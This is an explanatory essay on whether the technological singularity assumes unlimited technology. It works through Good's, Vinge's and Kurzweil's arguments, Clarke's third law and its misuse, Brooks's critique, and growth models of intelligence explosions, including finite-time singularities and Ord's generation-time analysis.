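# Does the technological singularity assume magic? Physical limits and the claim that advanced technology can do anything

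## What the singularity argument says and what it needs from the physical world

The technological singularity is a predicted period when machine intelligence drives technological change faster or further than people can foresee. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point where a function is undefined, as when a formula divides by zero. John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, applied it to history in the 1950s. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam later recalled a conversation about how ever faster technological progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity", after which human affairs could not go on as people knew them.

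In the fullest version of the singularity argument, machines improve themselves, solve the open problems of science, build devices that can make nearly any object, and eventually carry intelligence out into the universe. Critics reply that such technology is magic, free of limits on matter, energy and time. Whether they are right depends on which version they mean, because the three best-known versions require quite different things of the physical world.

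### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Current writers mostly call such a machine a superintelligence, meaning an AI that outperforms the best humans, or large organisations of humans, at nearly all cognitive work.

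Good had made the point before. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) expected people to hand all the problems of science and technology over to the machines once the explosion came. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) predicted an "explosive" development in science, meaning one far faster than any before.

In 1965, Good estimated that simulating a whole brain would cost about a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, and doubted that anyone would spend more than roughly £100 million. He thought a machine with ordinary human abilities would be a bad bargain, but that one costing twice as much could probably be ultraintelligent. He expected that machine to design a larger and far more economical successor, whose cost he did not estimate. He also considered that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, because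 a brain above a certain size might run into problems of organisation, as overgrown businesses do, but he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. He guessed that the ultraintelligent machine would arrive in 1978, and later softened this to "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. Neither prediction came true, which counts against his forecast but less against his argument, which does not depend on a date.

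In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge applied von Neumann's word "singularity" to Good's machine. Vinge used it to mean the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, and thought the name fit because people would then have to throw away their models of the future. He listed four ways to get there: a single computer, a large network that "wakes up", a close coupling of people with computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. All but the biological route depend largely on better hardware, and the steady trend in hardware led him to say he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

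Vinge argued for speed by analogy. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works. Humans can try out possibilities in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such trials at much higher speed would outpace humans as humans outpace animals. Vinge admitted that he had only analogies to offer about what would follow a month or two later.

Vinge also described what would happen if he were wrong. Single neurons might compute far more than most researchers assumed, in which case the computers of 1992 could be ten billion times less powerful than the brain. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex machines. People would have some very powerful computers, but none would become conscious.

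In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) argues from the history of technology. He claims that each stage of technology supplies the tools for making the next, so progress grows exponentially, multiplying by a constant factor in each period. The growth rate itself also rises, he argues, because people put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. Any one method eventually reaches its limits. Kurzweil expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and another method to take over, as transistors had taken over from vacuum tubes. His main evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, which showed speed per dollar doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

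In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his best-known book, Kurzweil (2005) defined the singularity as a future period of change so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He expected the twenty-first century to produce roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. His 2024 restatement, *The Singularity is Nearer*, describes the event as a merger of people with AI, with nanotechnology linking human brains to computers elsewhere, and keeps his earlier date of around 2045. He reports that by 2024 a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. This is evidence about computing, but it doesn't establish whether laboratories and factories improve at the same rate.

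### The chain of steps

None of the three authors numbers his premises, but the full argument, reconstructed, goes roughly like this:

1. Capability growth speeds up. AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems (recursive self-improvement), so each round goes faster or further than the one before.
2. Computing grows to support it. Chips keep getting cheaper, better or more numerous.
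3. Intelligence yields new knowledge. Machines solve open problems in physics, chemistry and medicine at something like the speed at which they think.
4. Knowledge yields tools that can make almost anything. The usual candidate is molecular manufacturing, the proposed building of products by machines that place molecules one by one.
5. Factories multiply. The new tools copy themselves, or build one another, quickly enough to change the world in years.
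6. Energy suffices to run all of it.

Vinge argues that if minds well beyond human ones steer events, people cannot foresee where those events will go. This argument requires little more than accelerating capability and the computing to run it, and it does not depend on anyone building a molecular factory. But it makes only the new minds' choices unpredictable, and the laws of physics still constrain what they can do. A beginner at chess cannot predict a grandmaster's next move but can predict that the bishop will stay on squares of its own colour. Vinge sometimes goes further, as when he expects developments that people had placed a million years away to arrive within the next century. That prediction also requires new knowledge and new tools.

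Good needs new knowledge too, since he promised monthly "giant strides" in medicine and other pressing fields. He imagined robots that would take orders from people while their "brains" sat in the main machines, but nothing in his argument hangs on them. It is the knowledge step that drew an objection at once: an editor of the volume that carried the 1962 essay appended a note warning that some scientific problems might hold out for a very long time even against a very good artificial intelligence. (The example was psychical research.)

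Kurzweil's argument needs everything on the list. In 2005 he wrote that nanotechnology-based manufacturing devices would, in the 2020s, make "almost any physical product" from cheap raw materials and information. He used this prediction to answer the worry that longer lives would exhaust the Earth's materials, so that answer fails if the devices don't appear. He accepted an opponent's estimate that self-replicating devices built molecule by molecule would take a hundred years at the current rate of progress, but used his law of accelerating returns to shorten this to 25 calendar years. In his final epoch, intelligence spreads through the matter and energy of the universe, which would require manufacturing and power on an enormous scale.

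The argument depends more on the step from intelligence to knowledge than its place in the list suggests. Kurzweil asked what a thousand scientists would achieve if each were a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thought a thousand times faster. He answered that one year would be like a millennium, and that at a million times the speed, an hour would bring a century of progress. This arithmetic is right if progress depends only on thinking time. But scientists may also have to wait for a cell culture to grow or a telescope to be built, which would slow progress by an amount that can't be calculated from their thinking speed alone.

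The early steps also depend on the physical world more than they seem to. Chips are made in factories and run on electricity, so growth in computing depends on the last two steps. Good recognized a version of this when he suggested that a machine unwilling to design its own replacement could improve itself "by acquiring new equipment". Better software can get more out of existing chips, and how much more matters a great deal to his version of the argument and to Vinge's.

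A longer chain is also less likely to hold. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has an 80 per cent chance of holding if the steps before it hold. The two steps that Vinge's horizon requires then have a 64 per cent chance of both holding, and all six have about a 26 per cent chance.

As of late 2026, AI laboratories report that AI systems do a growing share of the research behind the next AI systems. If the reports are right, recursive self-improvement, a premise of the singularity argument, is partly under way. People then need to know how much of what the argument predicts will follow, and how soon.

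### Three kinds of limit

A physical limit is set by the laws of nature, and no design can pass it. Any refrigerator left open in a closed kitchen will warm the room, because it releases the heat it takes from the air along with the heat of its own motor. An engineering limit depends on what people can currently design and build, and better designs may move it. An example is the battery life of a phone that needs charging every night. A resource limit comes from the energy, materials, equipment or time available. A bakery with one oven can bake only so many loaves before it opens, however good the recipe.

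Kurzweil expects computing to keep growing even after transistors reach what he calls their physical limits, by which he means the limits of one device. A different device might pass them, so they are engineering limits. His law of accelerating returns is essentially a claim that engineering limits keep moving, and it gives no reason to expect a physical limit to move. He also thinks that success attracts resources.

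The claim that technology will become very powerful is different from the unlimited-technology claim, which is that sufficiently advanced technology could do anything. A machine that could think a million times faster than a person and cure every disease still couldn't cool a kitchen with an open refrigerator. People often move from the first claim to the second by citing Clarke's third law, the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's remark that sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic.

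Good, Vinge and Kurzweil do not claim that advanced technology can do anything. Good wanted to take some of "the magic out of the brain". Vinge says immortality may mean only a lifetime as long as people can make the universe survive. Kurzweil calls the coming growth rates extreme but finite, and distinguishes living as long as one wants from living forever. Readers may understandably miss these qualifications because some of the language is extravagant. Vinge writes of "benevolent gods", and Kurzweil of intelligence "trillions of trillions of times" more powerful than human intelligence.

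### Two charges

The claim that the singularity assumes magic can mean that the idea, once spelled out, contradicts itself or the laws of physics. It can also mean that the idea is coherent but ignores the resources it would require.

In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess comes close to calling the singularity argument incoherent. He starts with Kurzweil's figures, in which a twentieth century's worth of progress takes fourteen years and then only seven, and keeps halving the time. After fifteen periods, about 27 years in all, the same amount of technological change takes about eight hours. Bess finds this palpably absurd, but Kurzweil had already written of a century of progress in an hour and evidently did not see it as a problem. To show that the argument is contradictory, and not just that its result seems absurd, a critic has to show either that some quantity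 in the model really becomes infinite at a definite date, or that some particular physical process cannot go that fast.

Bess's other example fits the charge about costs better. In a nuclear chain reaction, each splitting atom releases neutrons that split more atoms, and the number of splitting atoms doubles repeatedly within microseconds. The doubling stops when the reaction uses up its fuel or blows the fuel apart. Bess concludes that every exponential process in the real world ends in a similar way. He is surely right, and Kurzweil says something similar about each single method. But the example also helps the singularity argument, because the reaction stops only after it has made, in Bess's own words, a large explosion. The argument therefore depends on how far the growth gets before it stops.

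In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) makes the objection about costs more carefully. He disputes the assumption that growth will keep accelerating while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, and he does not claim that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible. But he points out that in many fields good ideas become harder to find. The number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts about every two years, held between 1971 and 2014 only because firms put in far more labour and money as the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold.

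Kurzweil could accept all these figures, because his law includes the growing expenditure and computing did keep improving. The disagreement is over whether the inputs can keep growing. Machines that do research would supply one input, skilled labour, in larger quantities than any firm could hire. Any remaining bottleneck (a slow or scarce input that limits the whole process however abundant the others are) would then have to be in the experiments, equipment, materials or energy that the researchers use.

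## Clarke's third law and the step from looking like magic to having no limits

Clarke's third law says that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. Enthusiasts quote it as if it meant that machines will be able to do anything, while critics quote it to warn against such claims. The law comes from a book of essays on the limits of the possible, in which Clarke set some very firm limits.

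### How Clarke came to write it

The book is *Profiles of the Future* (1962). Clarke began the essays behind it in 1958, according to the Arthur C. Clarke Foundation's *Arthur C Clarke*, though he remembered starting in 1961. In the opening chapters he collects examples of experts who declared something impossible, often shortly before somebody did it. He sorts their mistakes into failures of nerve, where the expert had all the necessary facts but refused to accept what they implied, and failures of imagination, where the decisive fact was still undiscovered and the expert did not allow for that.

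In 1962 the essay "Hazards of Prophecy: The Failure of Imagination" contained only one "Clarke's Law": a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, and one who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. What became the second law was a remark in the same essay, that people can find the limits of the possible only by going a little way past them into the impossible. The famous third law is younger. Clarke published it in a letter to the journal *Science* in January 1968, under the title "Clarke's Third Law on UFO's", and put it into the essay when he revised the book in 1973. Three laws had been enough for Newton, he joked, so he would stop there. (He later added a fourth, that for every expert there is an equal and opposite expert.)

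The essay makes it fairly clear that by magic Clarke meant technology that observers lack the concepts to understand. In an abridged reprint, *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), he imagines showing modern machines to Archimedes, Leonardo da Vinci, Galileo and Benjamin Franklin. The workmanship of a diesel engine or a helicopter would astonish them, but they would soon see how it worked. They would not understand a computer or a nuclear reactor, because they had no concept of things like electron beams and atomic fission.

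A technology doesn't have to be complex to look like magic. An early atomic bomb worked by banging two lumps of metal together. Yet a scientist of 1890, told that two pieces of uranium would release as much energy as ten thousand tons of burning coal, would have called this magic. Clarke gives the scientist's argument: energy has to come from somewhere, such as a chemical reaction, a battery or a coiled spring, and here there is no such source. The principle is correct, and the bomb obeys it, but the scientist wrongly assumed that he knew every source of energy. When the bomb releases that much energy, the products of the explosion weigh about three grams less than the uranium did, and the missing mass accounts for the energy.

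Clarke included himself among the people whom later technology would have baffled. In the foreword to the 1999 edition, quoted at length in *Quotes* (Arsov, 2025), he writes that in 1962 he would have accepted a book-sized object that held a whole library, but would have protested that no imaginable technology could find any word in it instantly and display it in scores of typefaces.

### What Clarke thought technology could never do

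Clarke's stated aim in *Profiles of the Future* was to mark out the boundaries within which all possible futures must lie. He thought it as certain as anything can be that no signal or object will ever travel faster than light. People on Earth and Mars will therefore never be able to hold a conversation, because each message takes at least three minutes to arrive. He also ruled out travel into the past. Even if people could reach any star instantly, he wrote, they could never get to know the universe. The galaxies then within reach of telescopes held about 10²⁰ stars, and a directory of them would have more pages than all the books ever printed.

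Clarke's treatment of antigravity is more instructive because he set a limit on a machine without knowing how it would work. He felt sure that people would eventually find a way to neutralise or overpower gravity, although he knew of no physics that would let them. He calculated that making a ton of matter permanently weightless must take at least as much energy as lifting it clear of the Earth, which equals the energy needed to raise four thousand tons by one mile. Otherwise, an engineer could make an object weightless at the foot of a tower, carry it up without using energy, restore its weight and let it fall, creating energy from nothing each time.

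The chapter "Aladdin's Lamp" describes a replicator, a machine that copies any object. It has a store of raw materials, a memory that holds the instructions for each product, and an "organiser" that applies the instructions to the materials. It could make anything within its limits of size, mass and complexity, and possessions would become as cheap as dirt. But it would have to signal for help if it ran out of an essential ingredient. A more advanced version might make its own elements out of water and air, but Clarke noted that it would release more energy than a hydrogen bomb unless its designers balanced the masses carefully. He estimated that the prototype would cost trillions, spread over a few centuries. He thought the next one would cost nothing because the prototype would build it, but a machine that builds a copy of itself still uses up materials, energy and time.

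Clarke believed that people will achieve anything theoretically possible, whatever the technical difficulties, if they want it enough. In the terms of the previous section, he treated physical limits as permanent, and engineering and resource limits as obstacles that somebody will eventually remove. He could ignore how long that would take because he said he cared only about what people could do, not when. But the singularity argument depends on timing, since it claims that machines will transform the world within years. Even a reader who accepts everything in *Profiles of the Future* therefore has no reason yet to expect a singularity.

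### The missing premise

Written out, the argument from Clarke's law to unlimited technology looks like this:

1. Sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic.
2. Magic can do anything.
3. Therefore, sufficiently advanced technology can do anything.

The conclusion doesn't follow. It would follow if things that an observer cannot tell apart always had the same powers, but that premise is missing from the argument, and it is false. A shopkeeper may be unable to tell a forged banknote from a real one, and the bank will still refuse it. "Indistinguishable" is a word about the observer. Clarke's law is about somebody who lacks an explanation, and the lack of an explanation leaves open what the device can do. (It is also doubtful that magic can do anything. The genies in stories often stop at three wishes.)

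Not knowing the limits of a future machine doesn't show that it has none. That inference doesn't rely on magic, but it depends on the unstated assumption that if the machine had a limit, somebody would already know it. People usually discover the limits of unfamiliar machines by reaching them.

Another misuse of the law is to reverse it and argue that because a proposal looks like magic, it must be advanced technology that somebody will one day build. Clarke claimed only that advanced technology will look like magic, and conjuring tricks, frauds and honest mistakes also look like magic.

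The word "sufficiently" also makes the law impossible to refute by example unless there is some independent measure of how advanced a technology is. If a critic points to an advanced machine that doesn't look like magic to anyone, a defender can always answer that it isn't advanced enough. That hardly matters for a witty remark about observers, but it's a good reason not to use the remark as evidence about what machines will do.

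### Newton and the iPhone

The best-known criticism of this way of thinking comes from Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. "The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions", his 2017 essay for MIT Technology Review, lists imagining magic as one of the sins. Brooks asks the reader to imagine bringing Isaac Newton from the late seventeenth century to the chapel of Trinity College, Cambridge, which he would recognise, and handing him an iPhone. The screen glows with vivid colours in the dark. The phone shows him a film of an English country scene, plays church music he knows, and displays the pages of his own annotated copy of the *Principia*.

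Newton had explained optics and gravity, but he never managed to separate chemistry from alchemy, and Brooks thinks he couldn't have given even a basic coherent account of the phone. After learning that it takes photographs, does arithmetic at incredible speed, counts his steps and lets him talk to people anywhere in the world, Newton might expect it to work for ever, as a prism does. He lived a century before Michael Faraday's birth and had no scientific understanding of electricity, so he would not guess that the phone needs recharging. He might also suppose that, since it can give light without fire, it can turn lead into gold.

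Brooks concludes that people are in Newton's position when they imagine future technology. If it is far enough from anything they understand, they don't know its limitations. Once it is indistinguishable from magic, no claim about it is falsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would show the claim to be wrong. He had met this problem in debates about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant autonomous agents that operate much like beings in the world. His opponents told him that he did not understand how powerful AGI would be. He calls this a faith-based argument and adds that everything in the universe has limits.

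Brooks's example is a good one, but it proves less than he concludes from it. Without understanding the phone at all, Newton could have used his laws of motion to predict that it would fall if he let go of it, and that it could not rise from his hand without pushing on something. He would not have known that its battery must run down, because physicists did not establish the conservation of energy until the middle of the nineteenth century. A physicist of 1890 would have understood the phone's circuits no better than Newton did, but would have known that an object giving out light and sound must draw on a store of energy that will run down. The physicist might have been badly wrong about how soon, as radium was about to show. So it's possible to know a limit without knowing the mechanism, as Clarke did with antigravity.

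A phone can't turn lead into gold, but nuclear reactions do change one element into another. Clarke notes that reactors have produced hundreds of tons of plutonium, an element people had to manufacture. In Arsov's extracts, he even suggested that a replicator might absorb its surplus energy by making lead or gold as ash. Newton's guess would therefore be wrong about the phone, but not absurd for every possible machine. Physics lets us make this distinction even when the machine is imaginary.

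The charge that such claims can never be refuted is right when their defenders answer every objection by saying that a superintelligence will find a way. A critic might ask how a machine would test a drug in an afternoon, then where it would get the materials, and receive the same answer each time. No objection could then count against the claim, and nobody could say what it predicts. But many claims about future machines are easy to refute because they give dates. Good expected his ultraintelligent machine in 1978. In a talk of about 1970, Clarke expected ultra-intelligent machines, probably by 2001, and said that all bets would be off once they came. Both dates passed without such a machine. Kurzweil promised his manufacturing devices for the 2020s, which leaves only a few years for them to appear.

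Brooks repeated the argument in an interview with the economist Russ Roberts (2018), who raised the objection that the other side could be right. Brooks answered that humans have limits, and so does everything humans have developed. This is a reply to the claim that technology will have no limits, but not to the weaker claim that machines will be far more capable than people. Brooks complained that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Sam Harris always fall back on saying that AI will be more powerful than he can imagine. If they do, that is a poor argument, but it is not a claim that AI's power will be unlimited. A quantity can be greater than most people can imagine and still be finite, like the distance to the nearest star, which astronomers have measured.

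Brooks's 2017 account of the state of AI is now out of date. He wrote that AGI research was stuck on the problems in reasoning and common sense that had held it up for at least fifty years. He said a program that could label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park" had no chance of answering whether a person can eat a Frisbee or whether a three-month-old can play. Large language models now routinely answer such questions, and the same model can also translate a letter or write a program.

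Brooks (2025), in *AI*, concedes part of this in comments on a column he wrote in 1988. The column made fun of a 1949 forecast that machines would work as stenographers and translators, and a 1962 forecast that people would soon program computers by conversing in English with neural networks. He now calls both forecasts "directionally right" but maintains that they were unwarranted at the time, and his figures support him. The machines that now translate multiply roughly a hundred billion times faster than the computers of 1949, and the language models have more than a billion times as many adjustable weights as the network planned in 1962. Nobody at the time could have known whether or when such machines would exist. Brooks still regards generative AI and humanoid robots as the centres of two "maelstroms of hype".

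Brooks is still right that a technology can have limits we don't know about, however good AI has become. But his reason for applying this point to AI as a whole is weaker now. When he wrote that the properties of AGI were completely unknown, there was little to test a prediction against. Researchers can now measure capable, fairly general systems, and a forecaster who wants to be taken seriously can say which task AI will do and by what date.

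### Failed verdicts of impossibility

Not knowing a device's limits is also not evidence that they are low. If someone had described the iPhone to Newton before he saw one, he would surely have been more likely to underestimate what it could do than to think it could make gold. Brooks allows for this kind of underestimate. His essay opens with the futurist Roy Amara's saying that people tend to overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run, and Brooks thought people were probably underestimating AI's long-run prospects.

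Clarke's first law turns this into an objection to sceptics, and he has many cases to support it. In 1926, for example, a Professor Bickerton argued that nobody could shoot anything to the Moon. To escape the Earth, a projectile needs a speed of seven miles a second, or about 15,000 calories of energy per gram. Nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive he knew, yields less than 1,500 calories per gram, too little to carry even itself away from the Earth, so he judged the idea "basically impossible". His arithmetic was right, but Clarke, in Arsov's extracts, finds two mistakes in his reasoning. Kerosene burned with liquid oxygen contains much more energy by weight than nitroglycerine. And the fuel doesn't have to escape, because a rocket can burn many tons of it near the ground to send up a small load. In 1959 a Soviet rocket used several hundred tons of fuel to put half a ton on the Moon.

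The philosopher Auguste Comte made a different kind of mistake when he wrote in 1835 that people could never know anything of the chemical composition of the heavenly bodies. He said this because he couldn't see how anyone would find out, not because a law of physics ruled it out. The spectroscope later made this possible by splitting starlight into its colours and revealing lines that identify the elements. Clarke doesn't blame Comte for failing to imagine the instrument.

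Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, misjudged what people would pay for. In 1945 he correctly calculated that a very long-range rocket would have to be more than 90 per cent fuel, and he let the House of Lords conclude that it was impracticable. A rocket able to carry an atomic bomb between continents would have to weigh about 200 tons, compared with 14 for the German V-2. The Americans virtually gave up on long-range rockets for several years, but the Soviet Union built one that size.

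This record doesn't establish that a scientist's "impossible" is "very probably wrong", because Clarke was looking for failures. Testing that claim would require collecting all such verdicts, including the many that were forgotten because no later event contradicted them. Clarke doesn't attempt this. His cases also differ in kind. In the 1970 talk, he describes a British official who misjudged the telephone's usefulness, seeing no need for it because Britain had plenty of messenger boys. Clarke admits that another of his stories, about a committee that turned down the printing press, may be apocryphal.

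Clarke offers one rough check on his own argument by listing sixteen inventions that people had expected for hundreds or thousands of years. Cars, flying machines, submarines, spaceships and telephones now exist, but immortality, invisibility, levitation, teleportation, telepathy and communication with the dead do not. By a generous count, about half of the list exists. Neither this list nor his collection of failed verdicts is a fair sample, but the list includes long-expected inventions that have not arrived, which the collection leaves out.

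Clarke's own failed predictions support the same point. In 1989 two chemists claimed to have produced nuclear energy at about room temperature, a process called cold fusion. After most scientists had dismissed the claim, Clarke insisted that the matter was far from closed, and in 1999 he wrote of a real possibility of unlimited clean, cheap energy early in the next century. That energy has not arrived. His old chapter on hovercraft embarrassed him so much that he reprinted it nearly unchanged as an example of the perils of prediction. The private hovercraft was possible, and Clarke imported one to Sri Lanka, but it steered badly, used too much fuel, and sank onto the sand when he tore its rubber skirt on some brushwood.

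None of the devices that proved the experts wrong in Clarke's cases broke a law of physics. Bickerton applied a real physical limit to the wrong object, Comte mistook an engineering limit for a permanent one, and Cherwell treated an enormous cost as decisive. These cases are a good reason to distrust experts who say that something is too difficult or too expensive, but very little reason to doubt them when they say that it would need more energy than there is.

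Revisions to the laws of physics can add limits as well as remove them, so they won't necessarily help people who hope for unlimited technology. Newton's mechanics sets no maximum speed. The light-speed limit, which Clarke thought the most certain, came from relativity, and he lists relativity among the discoveries nobody had foreseen.

### Methods that nobody would recognise

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argue that a mind stronger than any human may use methods that people would not recognise. This is a better argument than the one from Clarke's law, because it doesn't depend on unlimited power, only on physics allowing some useful things that nobody has thought of yet. For example, someone who tried to list every possible weapon in 1890 would have left out the uranium bomb, which is more powerful than anything on the list.

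But the fact that there may be methods nobody has thought of doesn't mean there is one for a given problem. A stronger mind might well find a way to do something that nobody can currently see how to do, as with Comte and the stars. The speed of light would still limit that mind unless the physics turns out to be wrong, and anyone who expects that should say so.

Surprising methods also need equipment. Clarke thought that people were bound to harness fission once physicists had discovered it, but that without the pressure of war this might have taken most of a century. His account of Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical computers, is a closer match for a mind ahead of its time. According to Clarke, Babbage had worked out the principles of automatic computing by 1819. He had a government grant that eventually reached £17,000 and spent much of his own fortune, but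 he never finished the machine because nobody at the time could make cogs and gears precisely enough. A dozen years after his death, a biographer wrote that the engine would doubtless remain a theoretical possibility forever, which electronic computers proved wrong in the 1940s. A much cleverer Babbage might have improved the machine tools sooner or designed an engine that worked with rougher gears, but he would have had to do one or the other to finish it.

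## Whether growth can become infinite

Many models of an intelligence explosion start from one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is some measure of how capable AI systems are, and dA/dt is the speed at which A grows. The constant k sets the general pace. The exponent r measures feedback, or how much faster a more capable system improves. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of improvement, and A grows exponentially. If r is less than 1, doubling A less than doubles the speed, so the percentage growth rate falls as A rises. If r is more than 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and A reaches infinity on a definite date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

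The date is easy to calculate. The time A takes to climb a small step equals the height of the step divided by the speed at that point. Adding up these times from a starting value A₀ all the way to infinity gives

T = A₀^(1−r) / (k(r − 1))

Suppose A starts at 1, k is 0.5 a year and r is 1.5. Then T is 1/(0.5 × 0.5), or 4 years. A takes two years to grow from 1 to 4, one year from 4 to 16 and six months from 16 to 64, and each further factor of four takes half as long as the one before. There are infinitely many of these periods, but they add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4). Near the end, A grows from a thousand to a million in about 45 days and from a million to a trillion in about a day and a half, then becomes infinite about two minutes later.

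With the same start and the same k, other exponents give very different results:

| Exponent r | Time to reach a thousand | Time to reach a million | Time to reach a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 122 years | 3,996 years | 4 million years |
| 1 | 13.8 years | 27.6 years | 55.3 years |
| 1.5 | 3.87 years | 3.996 years | 4 years, less two minutes |

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, give the same formula as an upper bound. If capability always grows at least as fast as the equation with r above 1, it becomes infinite no later than T. If r is 1 or less and k stays below some fixed value, capability never becomes infinite.

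### How the exponent could exceed 1

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord explains how the exponent could exceed 1 even if good ideas become harder to find, as Thorstad argues they do. Economists often describe research with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995, in which A is the stock of ideas and each idea makes the next one harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent is therefore 1 − β, where β is positive. Hiring more researchers helps, but they duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number multiplies their output by only 2^λ, with λ at most 1.

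Suppose AI systems do the research, and A is how efficiently they use computing. Doubling A then doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, and the exponent rises to 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β. Progress can therefore accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, provided that the AI workforce grows fast enough to make up for it.

### Each round takes time

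In the growth equation, improvement is continuous. But AI systems improve in rounds, because somebody has to build and train one system before it can help build the next. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and shows that whether growth can become infinite depends on it.

If every round takes three months, four years contain sixteen rounds. Each round may multiply A by a thousand or by a trillion, but sixteen multiplications by finite numbers still give a finite number. The same holds if rounds get shorter but never take less than some fixed minimum, such as a second. A can become infinite by a given date only if it goes through infinitely many rounds before then, which requires the generation time to shrink towards zero.

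The length of each round also has to shrink quickly. If the rounds last a year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. If they last a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, their length still shrinks towards zero, but the total has no upper bound, so A stays finite at every date. The size of each gain matters much less, because if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, adding one unit to A in each round is enough to reach infinity.

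Continuous equations work well for some kinds of feedback. When a microphone picks up a loudspeaker 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, which are too short to matter for most purposes, whereas a round of AI development can take months or years.

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described the most famous case of shrinking rounds. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems running on them take over the research that makes them faster. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and computing speed becomes infinite after four years. The arithmetic is correct, but the twenty-first doubling would take one minute. In that minute the machines would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation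 of chips. Thinking faster shortens only the design work. Later sections cover how fast factories can build things.

Software improves in shorter rounds than hardware. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, improving software has the shortest delays, which come from training new models, while expanding chip production has the longest, because it requires new factories. In Ord's examples, developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades, finding a better training method takes months, and rewriting the program that surrounds a model and hands it tasks takes seconds. An AI system could go through an enormous number of these seconds-long rounds, but they change only a small part of what makes it capable, so he expects the gains to run out soon unless the rest improves too. He thinks it highly unlikely that anyone can make the rounds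 arbitrarily short.

If the generation time stops shrinking and each round still multiplies A by the same factor, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Ord thinks a sequence like this is plausible: growth is exponential at the speed of human research, accelerates as machines take over and the rounds get shorter, becomes exponential again at machine speed, and finally levels off.

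### Faster than exponential but never infinite

Between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity there is a middle case, which Ord illustrates with the equation

dA/dt = A log A

Here the percentage growth rate rises with A, but only in proportion to the logarithm of A, which is roughly its number of digits. If A starts at 10 and we multiply the right-hand side by 0.5 a year to match the pace of the earlier example, the number of zeros in A doubles every 1.4 years. A reaches 100 after 1.4 years, 10,000 after 2.8 and 100 million after 4.2. After 14 years it has about 1,100 zeros, but it is still finite then and at every later date.

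Few continuous equations produce growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite. Replacing log A with its square, or with any power above 1, brings the infinity back. But once rounds have a minimum length, such growth becomes the normal result of strong feedback. For example, the continuous equation with r = 2 reaches infinity, while the same rule applied in rounds of fixed length behaves much like A log A. So if AI capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, that would be alarming, but it wouldn't show that capability was about to become infinite.

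### What would be incoherent

The singularity argument would contradict itself if it included the claim that a physical quantity really becomes infinite, but it's hard to find anyone who claims this. Ord is not sure that anybody working on these models believes it; they typically expect the equation to stop matching reality before the date when it gives an infinite value. Walsh, a critic, notes in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that many proponents argue only for exponential growth, which stays finite at every date.

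An equation that wrongly predicts an infinite value by some date can still describe real growth before then. Thorstad cites a 1960 model that predicted the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the total would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad reasonably uses this case to warn against assuming that rapid growth will continue, but the population did grow rapidly for a time, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975.

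Some infinities are also harmless, because they come from the choice of measure. Ord's example is the average time a machine works between mistakes. If its accuracy on some kind of task rises from 99 per cent to 100 per cent, that average becomes infinite, although nothing extraordinary has happened. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses a similar measure called the time horizon, which is based on the length of the tasks a system can complete. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kind of task tested, but the system might still be bad at other things.

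Every computer runs on a finite supply of power, so none can perform an infinite number of computations per second. Jafari and colleagues use limits on power, cooling and memory to set upper bounds on the rate of improvement, and show when those bounds rule out growth becoming infinite.

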